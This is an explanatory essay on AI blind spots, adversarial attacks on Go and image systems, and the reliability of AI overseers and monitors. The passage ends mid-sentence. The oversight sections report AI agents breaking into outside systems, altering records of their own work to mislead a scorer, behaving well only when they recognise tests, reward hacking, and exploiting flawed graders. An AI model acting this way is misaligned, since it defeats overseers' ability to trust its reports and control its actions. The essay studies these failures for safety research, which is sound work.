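AI's strongest recent results are in mathematics. In 2026, OpenAI's agents showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down under a smooth outside force. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, open since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between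 1992 and 2025.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a mistaken plus or minus sign. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that writes mathematics in that form.

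To make such a proof, the author writes out every step in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then checks that each step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the basic assumptions or from results it has already checked. It rejects a step that only looks plausible or usually works, so a sign error that breaks the argument makes the proof fail.

A checked proof stands even if its author is bad at other kinds of mathematics or produced a thousand bad proofs first, because the checker examines only the proof itself. KataGo's users had no such independent check. When the network evaluated a ring of stones as safe, they could test that only with more search guided by the same network.

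People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, for example, allows an outside force to act on the fluid. Someone who thought it covered the case with no outside force would have misunderstood a correct proof, and other researchers needed a separate proof for that case. Checking the statement is usually much easier than checking the whole proof, because the statement may take a page while the proof takes hundreds.

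These results don't show that AI is better than mathematicians at mathematics in general. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. That is impressive for open problems, but people have solved many problems that were never on the list. The claim that an AI proved a particular theorem is narrower and far more durable, because no later opponent or test can undo the proof.

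Mathematicians have to read the 55% of manuscripts without a computer-checkable proof to check them. Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is a low error rate for work on open problems, but one day was too short for anyone to read most of the others closely.

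## Why do strong systems have blind spots, and does scale remove them?

KataGo had learned from 57 million games against itself when the ring attack appeared, but it still missed defensive moves that a near-beginner might have found. More self-play would probably not have helped much, because the program's own moves determine which positions it practises on.

### Positions that good players avoid

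Self-play mostly produces positions that two copies of the same good player would reach, and these rarely include a large, vulnerable ring of stones. David Wu estimates that such rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. A notable case comes up in top professional play every few years.

Rarity alone doesn't explain the mistake, because KataGo copes well with countless other positions it has never met. Wu's explanation starts from the way a convolutional network moves information, from each point to its neighbours. A simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals along the stones:

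1. A stone receives a total of three liberties from its neighbour to the east.
2. It has one empty point of its own to the north, so the total becomes four.
3. The four goes on to the neighbour to the west, while a separate total travels the other way.

If the group is shaped like a line or a tree, the network counts each liberty once and gets the right total. In a ring, the total goes round more than once, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times. A group that has almost run out of liberties then looks safe. A correct method would have to track where each liberty came from, which takes up more of the network's capacity. Training hardly ever rewards this, since the simple method works in more than 99.9% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

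Wu tested part of this explanation by editing positions that KataGo had misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the group inside it surrounded, the mistake disappeared. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were mostly inside or outside. This is good evidence that the closed loop causes the error.

Some evidence also suggests that KataGo had lacked examples. Two months after it began practising from ring positions, the network's judgement of many rings had changed dramatically. The explanation about passing totals between neighbours is less certain, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also misjudged rings. Wu had been only a little over 70% confident in his account, and had said before that experiment that a transformer might or might not do better. Tseng and colleagues now think self-play itself is a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strength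 and way of thinking may discourage a program from exploring.

### Rules of thumb that usually work

The gift attack shows that a network can have a blind spot even for a shape it has seen many times. Treating that shape as harmless is nearly always right, so more ordinary games would have given the network more evidence for the same wrong generalisation.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but fails elsewhere. Image classifiers seem to use colour as a shortcut. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Changing the colours but not the brightness could push a network's accuracy below 10%, which is worse than guessing. A person would still recognise a green horse as a horse. The reading programs that were misled by one added sentence were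 probably using a shortcut too, by looking for an answer near words that matched the question.

Shortcuts and missing examples are hard to separate as causes of blind spots, because a shortcut survives training only if the examples that would expose it are rare, and a rare position causes mistakes only if the network has learned a rule that gets it wrong. The distinction matters more for repairs, since a developer who knows the shortcut can write examples that break it, as Wu did for rings, but someone has to discover the shortcut first.

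### Cycles among players

Self-play, which trains each version of a program to beat the one before, also assumes that the new version will beat all the earlier ones, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. This assumption is safe only if a single rating per player explains every result.

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any two-player zero-sum game with the same rules for both sides splits into two parts, one that ratings explain and one that consists of cycles. The table uses invented numbers to show this split for KataGo, a novice and the adversary that beats KataGo. A positive result is a win for the first player named, and a larger number means a more one-sided contest. Each player's rating is its average result against all three players, counting zero against itself, which gives KataGo (4 − 1) / 3 = 1, the novice 0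 and the adversary −1.

| Contest | Result | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo against the novice | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| The novice against the adversary | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| The adversary against KataGo | +1 | −2 | +3 |

The ratings put KataGo first and the adversary last, which fairly summarizes how well they play Go. But the cyclic part of the results is larger than any rating difference, so the ratings predict the wrong winner in one of the three matchups.

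Nobody can measure the cyclic part of a real game by testing a limited set of players. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a player who seems worse than everyone else may belong to a cycle that nobody has seen in full. Someone who had only watched rock play against paper would conclude that rock was useless. Similarly, before the attack on KataGo, nobody would have thought it worthwhile to test KataGo against a program that loses to novices.

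Czarnecki and colleagues were more optimistic about real games. They proved that Go contains an enormous cycle, but the proof depends on very artificial players. Each player uses its early stones to signal which strategy it is following, then wins or loses on purpose according to a fixed table. Half a Go board has room for a signal of about 1,000 binary digits, enough to distinguish 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. The proof therefore provides little evidence about cycles among good players.

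Czarnecki and colleagues relied on experiments for their claim that cycles become rarer near the top. They sampled about 1,000 players per game, using search programs set to different strengths, and found the spinning-top shape in every real game they tried. But their Go experiment used a 3-by-3 board, which has no room for a ring with stones both inside and outside it, and the sample contained no player trained to beat one particular opponent. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* offers some independent support from games between people. It also suggests that players tend to get stuck at ratings where cycles are common and improve more easily where cycles are rare.

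The cycle that Wang and colleagues found in Go counts against the strict, layered version of the model. Czarnecki and colleagues also have a looser version, which compares groups of strategies. In this version, one member of a strong group may lose to a weak player as long as the right mixture of the group's members does not. Go could easily fit this version, because a program as strong as KataGo that also handled rings correctly would beat the adversary.

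Czarnecki and colleagues had warned that learning algorithms can produce highly exploitable players that still meet their training goal, and gave OpenAI Five as an example. The Go result is therefore mostly consistent with their account of human play, but it shows that a high rating doesn't guarantee that a program is immune to cycles.

The repairs seem to have kept failing because KataGo lacked examples of new attacks, rather than because it forgot old ones. A commenter on Wu's explanation had suggested that KataGo might learn to guard against rings in one corner, then forget this while learning about the next corner, and so on in an endless cycle. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence, and played every version of KataGo against every adversary. With at least 16 visits, later versions of KataGo typically beat all the earlier adversaries, and later adversaries typically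 beat the earlier versions of KataGo, so neither side was going in circles. KataGo could still beat each old attack, perhaps because its training data still included games from every round, but it had no answer to the next one.

### Opponents who learn

A blind spot does more damage if the system stays the same while its opponents study it, as KataGo and several of the video-game programs did. A program that kept learning during the attack might have stayed ahead, since KataGo learned each defence with far less computing than the adversary needed to find the next attack. However, this would work only if the defender could see the attacker's practice games, and someone who has downloaded KataGo can train against a private copy. Constant updating should give more protection to a system that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can see the attacker's practice games.

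### Training against many opponents

If a copy of the program is too narrow an opponent, one remedy is to train against more varied ones. A well-known method, policy-space response oracles, keeps a population of players. It finds the mixture of them that is hardest to beat, trains a new player against that mixture, adds the new player to the population and repeats.

This helps a lot in small games full of cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues tried two versions of the method on Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing limited resources, and both did far better than self-play. Czarnecki and colleagues varied the size of the population in simplified versions of real games. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but above a certain size, training nearly always reached the strongest strategy. But their learner chose its strategies from a sample of about 1,000. In full-sized Go, nobody can list the strategies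 or work out how large a population they would need.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) got discouraging results with a more complicated game, the video game Street Fighter II. In *FightLadder*, they trained players by five methods, including a version of AlphaStar's league, then froze the highest-rated player from each method and trained an exploiter against it. For comparison, they also trained an exploiter against a player that had practised only against the game's built-in opponent. The table gives separate figures for players on the left and right of the screen.

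| Training method | Rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | – | 99% / 99% |
| Two independent learners | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two learners at different speeds | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play (past versions) | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

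Against perfect play, an exploiter could win no more than half its games. The league produced a left-hand player rated 600 points above the one from independent learning, yet the exploiter's win rate fell by only two percentage points, within the margin of error. Rating and exploitability measured almost unrelated things. People could also beat the trained players fairly consistently with simple tactics.

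None of these players was superhuman, and only the league's left-hand player rated above the game's built-in opponent. Unlike AlphaStar's league, the players also learned without human games to imitate. The experiment shows that a league doesn't guarantee robustness, but not how exploitable a much stronger player from a much larger league would be.

*DiffFP* (2025) gives some reasons why population methods fall short in practice. In theory, each new player is a best response to the existing ones. With a limited budget, training has to stop early, so the population fills up with half-trained players. Training each new player from scratch also takes a lot of computation, and adding players helps less as the population grows.

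Plain self-play sometimes reduces exploitability without any of this, as it did for Solly, the Liar's Poker program in *Beyond Reasoning*. This fits the explanation that blind spots come from missing examples, because self-play can cover far more of a small game than it can of Go.

### Searching for failures directly

Training a new opponent to find a blind spot takes a lot of computation. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) instead searched for positions that TiZero played badly. TiZero is a program that had learned simulated eleven-a-side football over 45 days, partly by self-play.

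The search begins with random arrangements of the players and the ball. It shifts everyone slightly, plays a short passage from the new arrangement, and keeps the arrangement if TiZero does worse there than in the best case found so far for that part of the pitch. To judge how badly TiZero is doing, the method puts another player, $R$, in TiZero's place:

$$\text{regret} = V(R, T) - V(T, T)$$

Here $T$ is TiZero. $V$ is the average score over four attempts, where an attempt counts as 1 if the first team named scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if nobody scores. A positive regret means $R$ did better than TiZero from the same position against the same opponent. The 51 choices for $R$ were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that come with the game.

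From random positions, TiZero was slightly better than these players. But the search found serious failures all over the pitch. In about 90% of the positions it collected, a supposedly weaker player did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to teammates who were plainly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. It also defended badly against opponents who moved slowly with the ball. TiZero's own players always sprint, so playing against copies of itself would have given it little practice against a slow dribbler.

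Many of these arrangements might never come up in a real match, because the search can put players anywhere. The adversary in Go had a harder task, since it had to steer KataGo from an empty board into a position that KataGo misjudged. The football results therefore show that blind spots are common, but not that an opponent could exploit them all. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training TiZero on the positions they found. This would help to show whether a system learns more from a broad collection of failures than from a single attacker's strategy.

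### Larger models and more data

Researchers have measured the effect of scale most carefully in image recognition. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, which is about 3%. They then fitted a formula for the network's error. With training images of ideal quality, it is

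$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the size of the network, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters stand for constants estimated from the experiments. Enlarging the network shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second. Neither affects $E$, the error that would remain with unlimited computing.

Scale did help. The team's largest network classified 73.7% of the attacked images correctly, almost three points better than the previous record. But the formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup> calculations. Those would take 25,000 of the leading processors of the time roughly 3,000 years.

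Such a forecast assumes that training methods stay the same, and a better method could prove it wrong. There is little sign of a better method so far on this test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the network from 2024 in first place on RobustBench, the standard ranking. *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 networks from the same CIFAR-10 ranking, the newest from 2024. Progress may have stalled because the problem is hard, or because researchers have moved on to other problems.

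Making image classifiers robust also seems to reduce their accuracy on unaltered images. The best robust network got 93.7% of these right, while ordinary networks score close to 100%. Go should be easier in this respect because, as Tseng and colleagues note, perfect play is also robust, so there is no fundamental conflict between the two goals, but their defences still failed.

There is less evidence on language models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites research showing that larger language models are more accurate on ordinary inputs but not consistently more robust. That research predates the leading models of 2026. A system can also use more computation when it answers, but in Go, longer searches worked much better against the gift attack than against rings.

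Scale therefore reduces some blind spots, but the evidence gives no reason to expect it to remove them all. On CIFAR-10, gains were slow and took a lot of compute even for networks trained specifically to resist attack. A larger model without such training could perform better on average and still have the same blind spots.

### People have blind spots too

To test whether people could beat the 90% ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their own team the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had got wrong. The three were right about 64% of the time, about 25% worse than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have got all the other test images right, they would have scored 90.5% on the whole set, almost exactly where the formula levels off.

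The team also gave the images to GPT-4 and used all four sets of answers to decide which images still matched their labels. They judged 727 images invalid. Some had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the image now seemed to show a different animal or vehicle. Without the invalid images, the network scored 79.5% and the people an estimated 96.5%.

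It is debatable whether those people made a mistake. If a picture of a horse has changed so much that everyone sees something else, the label may be wrong, which is why Bartoldson and colleagues blame the test. But the attacker changed no pixel by more than about 3%, and that was enough to turn correct human answers into incorrect ones, so it is reasonable to call this a weakness of human vision as well. Three researchers looking at tiny photographs are too few to show how common this weakness is.

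Other experiments suggest that the effect isn't limited to tiny photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues describe work in which Elsayed and colleagues used ordinary networks to create misleading images, which fooled people only when time was short. Gaziv and colleagues later attacked networks that had already had adversarial training, and the resulting images misled people more easily. Extra time did not always help. An attack on such a network apparently has to change features that people also rely on. If so, adversarial training may be making machines' mistakes more like people's.

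In all these experiments, the attacker designed the images against a network and then showed them to people. Bartoldson and colleagues say their human scores don't show how people would do against images designed to fool people. Results from Go suggest that the choice of target makes a big difference, because the adversary trained against KataGo won few games against other programs that also misjudged rings. People may look robust partly because nobody can copy a person, ask the copy a million questions and adjust the attack after each answer.

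This objection defeats the argument that a system with blind spots can't really be better than people. But people and machines still differ, because an attacker can actually copy a network, and a trick that works on one copy will work on the others. Tricks don't carry over as reliably from one person to another.

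## Can a superhuman system be trusted to oversee another AI?

People can judge a model's short answer on a familiar subject, but they can't check everything that current models produce. After Claude models broke into several outside computer systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for similar cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A person reading one record a minute for eight hours a day would have needed more than 50 years to get through those 9.2 million.

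One response is to have an AI oversee other AIs. The overseer might grade a model's answers during training, point out flaws to help a person judge them, or monitor a finished model and report suspicious behaviour. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, are already the main oversight of the agents that companies use internally. This approach is attractive if the overseer is better than people at recognising bad work, but that is a superhuman claim, and the evidence for it is usually about average-case performance. A model that gains from the overseer's mistakes may be more like KataGo's adversary than like its ordinary opponents.

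### The argument from vulnerable helpers

Gleave and McLean (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, set out this worry for FAR AI, a research organisation behind much of the work on KataGo. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most plans for making a powerful AI safe rely on other AI systems to train or check it. Gleave and McLean call these the helpers, and the powerful AI the main system.
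2. Helpers are exploitable by default.
3. If training rewards the main system for a helper's approval, it also rewards answers that the helper approves by mistake. Training therefore pushes the main system towards the helper's errors.
4. The plan can then fail even if the helper is very good on average.

Training makes many small adjustments that raise the score, whether or not the higher score is deserved, so the third step can happen without any intent to deceive on the main system's part.

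The evidence for the second step is the record of attacks. Gleave and McLean knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. In 2022, one of the best defences for image classifiers could guarantee the right answer on 77.8% of ImageNet photographs when an attacker made minute changes, but on only 54.6% when the changes were three times as large, which is still too small for a person to see. The poker program Cepheus is arguably an exception, but its developers could calculate its worst-case loss, and nobody can do that for a language model.

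How much danger a helper's errors pose depends on the main system's ability to exploit them and its incentive to do so. Ability depends on how much computing the main system has and how much it knows about the helper. Incentive depends largely on whether the helper's verdict feeds back into training. Gleave and McLean rated five approaches, using their own judgement rather than measurements:

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
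|---|---|---|---|
| A learned grader scores answers in training | Medium | High | High |
| A helper assists a human judge, for example through debate between AIs | Medium | High | High |
| The model imitates examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| The model learns from teams of its own copies | High | Low | Medium |
| A helper audits the model but does not train it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

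Debate and similar methods should make it harder for the main system to fool a person, but they don't protect against an answer that fools both the person and the helper. In the fourth approach, a model trained by imitation splits a hard question among copies of itself, and a new model learns from their combined answer. The copies have an incentive not to send each other misleading questions, but one copy's error can still spread to the rest.

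Imitation and auditing are the two lowest-risk approaches, but they also help least in training a model to do what people can't. Imitation stops at around human level, and auditing doesn't train the model.

In 2023, Gleave and McLean guessed that there was a 20% chance researchers would solve the robustness problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance they never would. They set a low standard for "solved", which required only that attackers have no practical way to cause a catastrophe. Attackers could still trick a system into giving them 10% more in a trade. Later attempts to repair KataGo failed, which gives some reason to keep the 20% estimate low.

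### How far the Go result carries over

The adversary that beat KataGo trained against a fixed version of it for about a million games and received the result of each one. Training a model against an AI grader can provide the same conditions. The grader often stays fixed for long stretches while the model submits a very large number of answers and receives a score for each. A score can be more useful than a win or a loss because it shows which of two failed attempts came closer.

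Go is a zero-sum game, so the adversary could succeed only at KataGo's expense, whereas a model in training can satisfy a good overseer by doing good work. In many tasks, that is probably the easiest way for the model to start improving its score. The adversary could also run KataGo's network to predict its replies, while a model normally learns about its overseer only through the scores it receives. An overseer can also read a finished piece of work from beginning to end before judging it, an advantage KataGo lacked.

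Exploits are also harder to detect in oversight than in Go. Anyone who knew the rules could see that KataGo had lost when its ring of stones was captured. But when an overseer judges work that people can't check, a successful exploit looks like any other approved answer, so developers may never learn that the overseer has a flaw to repair.

The Go result is good evidence that a strong overseer will have exploitable errors. It is weaker evidence that ordinary training will find them, because the Go adversary was trained solely to find such errors. Experiments with graders directly test whether ordinary training does.

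### Measuring the damage from a flawed grader

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. With too much of this training, a language model's scores can keep rising while its answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this overoptimisation and measures how it develops.

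Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then used the smaller models to improve a language model's answers and scored the results with the large model, treating its score as the true reward.

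The simplest method they tried is best-of-n selection. The language model writes $n$ answers to a question, and the small reward model picks its favourite. The true reward follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from those the starting model would normally give. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early benefit of selection, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the grader's errors reduce that benefit. The starting model's average reward is set to zero.

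Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, two values chosen for easy arithmetic. Then $R = d - 0.1d^2$, which gives these results:

| Distance $d$ | Answers per question, $n$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 2.5 |
| 7 | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 2.1 |
| 10 | 7 × 10<sup>43</sup> | 0 |

The reward peaks at $d = 5$. By $d = 10$ the benefit is gone, and further selection makes the answers worse than the starting model's. The small reward model's own score would keep rising, since in the experiments it eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$. Someone who saw only that score would think the answers were improving all the way down the table.

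With these invented constants, nobody could generate enough answers to reach the peak. Real graders can be much worse. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward rise and then fall within 60,000 answers per question, a distance of about 3.2. They had proposed the formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, so the larger test checked its predictions.

Random errors in the grader's scores can't easily explain the fall. In the simple case that Gao and colleagues analyse, such errors make the improvement smaller than the scores suggest but never reverse it. They think the grader learns rules that stop working on unusual answers. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in its training examples, it may keep giving higher scores as answers get longer, and heavy selection will then favour answers longer than any it learned from. KataGo's misjudgement of rings seems to be a similar fault.

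Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they trained the language model itself by reinforcement learning instead of selecting among its answers. Larger reward models and more training examples reduced the damage. A language model five times larger did not exploit the grader noticeably more, which is mildly reassuring for overseeing strong systems with weaker ones. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate a grader. They warn that their formulas may fail for models that can.

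Removing the separate grader doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a model directly on people's choices. With GPT-4 judging the answers, the formula used for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. It is also unclear how much human judgement a given amount of training requires. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of examples, and tries to supply the theory.

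These experiments support the third step of Gleave and McLean's argument, since training moved towards the grader's errors without any adversary looking for them. They also show that an imperfect grader can be useful, because the true reward rose before it fell. Developers could stop at the peak if they knew where it was. Gao and colleagues could locate it only because they had the large reward model to consult, and no equivalent exists for an overseer of work that people can't judge.

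### Keeping the overseer out of training

Gleave and McLean accept that an overseer is harder to exploit if it only evaluates a finished model. That model is not trained against the overseer and may have no information about what the overseer will test.

Some pressure can still reach the overseer. If an auditor objects to a model, its developers may change the training and try again until a version passes. This resembles best-of-n selection, with versions of a model in place of answers. Choosing the best of ten corresponds to a distance of only 1.2, well before the peak in the worked example, so a few retries should do little harm if the comparison holds. The pressure is more direct when the overseer reads something that was already graded in training. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had exposed its models' written reasoning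 to a good deal of grading pressure. A monitor that relies on this reasoning reads text that the model has learned to write partly for a grader.

A model may also recognise an evaluation without having practised on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it was good at noticing tests and behaving well in them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the model misbehaved about 8% of the time when researchers weakened the internal signal associated with recognising tests. This result counts against the original evaluation, but it also shows that a second method can expose the failure of the first.

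The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that some models have an incentive to mislead an evaluator even when there isn't one. OpenAI's agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own work because they believed a scorer would read them. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated and could not rule out better-hidden ones.

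An experiment listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026 found that audits before release can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. It would be much harder to catch a model that sabotages only when it is confident nobody is testing it. Keeping the overseer out of training removes most of the pressure that Gao and colleagues measured, but it gives less protection as models get better at recognising tests.

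### Updating the overseer

Developers who train a model against a grader control both, so they can collect the model's latest answers, have people judge them, and retrain the grader before the model drifts too far.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If developers divide the same total distance among $k$ successive graders, the true reward increases by

$$\beta d \log k$$

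The first few updates help most, since going from one grader to ten adds as much reward as going from ten to a hundred. This estimate, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that each new grader is as good as the last and that the distances simply add up. It also applies only to the part of the damage that grows with distance, so updates would not remove the effect of ordinary noise in the scores.

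A bigger difficulty is that each update needs a source of correct judgements. KataGo's developers could always get them by playing a game to the end. For a language model, the judgements come from people, and Gleave and McLean point out that the main system might find the grader's errors faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the people too. Updating is therefore most reliable for work that people can still check, where they least need a superhuman overseer.

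Automation can at least speed up the search for errors. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a method that finds ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounties, which pay people for finding such weaknesses. It compared an automated system with bounties run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed in October.

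That is a superhuman claim about red-teaming, with a fairly good human baseline, a large group of people with a financial reason to succeed. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and matching those people doesn't mean finding everything that a better-funded attacker would. A faster supply of attacks should help, since Tseng and colleagues thought defenders of Go programs needed one, but nobody has shown that it would be enough in Go.

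### Using several overseers

Suppose three overseers each miss one bad answer in ten. If their errors are unrelated, only one bad answer in a thousand will get past all three, but if they share the same blind spot, as many as one in ten could.

In Go, an adversary trained to beat KataGo seldom beat Leela Zero, but Pelrine adapted the same idea and often beat it. Using different overseers therefore seems to protect better against an attack fitted to one of them than against an opponent who has found a weakness they share.

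The calculation also changes if training uses all three verdicts. The model then earns a high score whenever all three overseers make the same mistake, and training can search for these cases even if they are rare. An overseer whose verdicts never enter training should be a better check on the other two. But overseers trained on similar data may have similar faults. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not hold in real use.

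A model is sometimes used to oversee itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that asks Claude, after each response, whether the conversation involves a harmful request. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1% of the rest.

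Those percentages measure agreement with another AI. If Claude and the stronger classifier both misjudge a conversation, their mistake isn't counted as an error. A user who has persuaded Claude that a harmful request is innocent may also have persuaded it to give a reassuring assessment. But the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed, so it doesn't make all the same errors. Zhang and colleagues use it as an additional layer of defence, which is the use this evidence supports.

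### Checking outputs exactly

The helper argument is very weak when the overseer is a proof checker, because training a model against a proof checker can't produce proofs that only look right. But most of what an overseer judges can't be checked with a proof checker.

Software tests are an intermediate case. A computer can establish with certainty that a program passes its tests, but the tests cover only some inputs, and a model may pass them without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, for catching it. Even when the test results are certain, developers may therefore need an imperfect monitor to check whether the model did the task.

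Exact checks can reduce how much an AI overseer has to decide. In Anthropic's search of 481 million records, the first stage looked for concrete signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude had to work out what had happened in only the 2% of records that the first stage passed on. Claude would not see any record that the first stage wrongly discarded, so developers would still need to sample the discarded records.

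### Monitoring in 2026

The best-documented failures of AI oversight so far have mostly been gaps in coverage, not clever exploits. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but Henry points out that it was not running at the time. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised access covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents. The AI agents running the search had overlooked another set of records, which contained a fourth. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name. Developers can fix such gaps by checking that monitors cover everything they should, but this would not make the monitors harder to exploit.

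Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore putting more effort into monitors that examine internal activity directly.

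One method translates that activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two networks together. The first describes the activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. A good reconstruction means that the description carries much of the original information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this.

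The method has the weakness one would expect from the reward-model experiments. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful description, so an untrue description could still score well. Both networks also start as copies of the model they are meant to explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings with other methods, and so far the descriptions have become more informative during training. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

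Outside reviewers came to a similar view of Anthropic's safeguards as a whole. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk had probably been low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to good safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

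The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues say their conclusions did not change during the company's review.

A risk that is low because models are limited may not stay low as they improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review with much more access to internal data, again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In either case, Anthropic would have to rely more on the monitors that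 its own interpretability team does not yet consider ready for the job.

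## How much testing would justify a superhuman claim?

Testing a system many times without a failure puts an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail in similar situations. That limit doesn't apply when an opponent looks for situations the tests missed. A claim of superhuman performance against such opponents needs evidence of how hard people have searched for failures.

### What a clean record proves

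Suppose a system has a fixed chance $p$ of failing in each trial, and that the trials are independent, so one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

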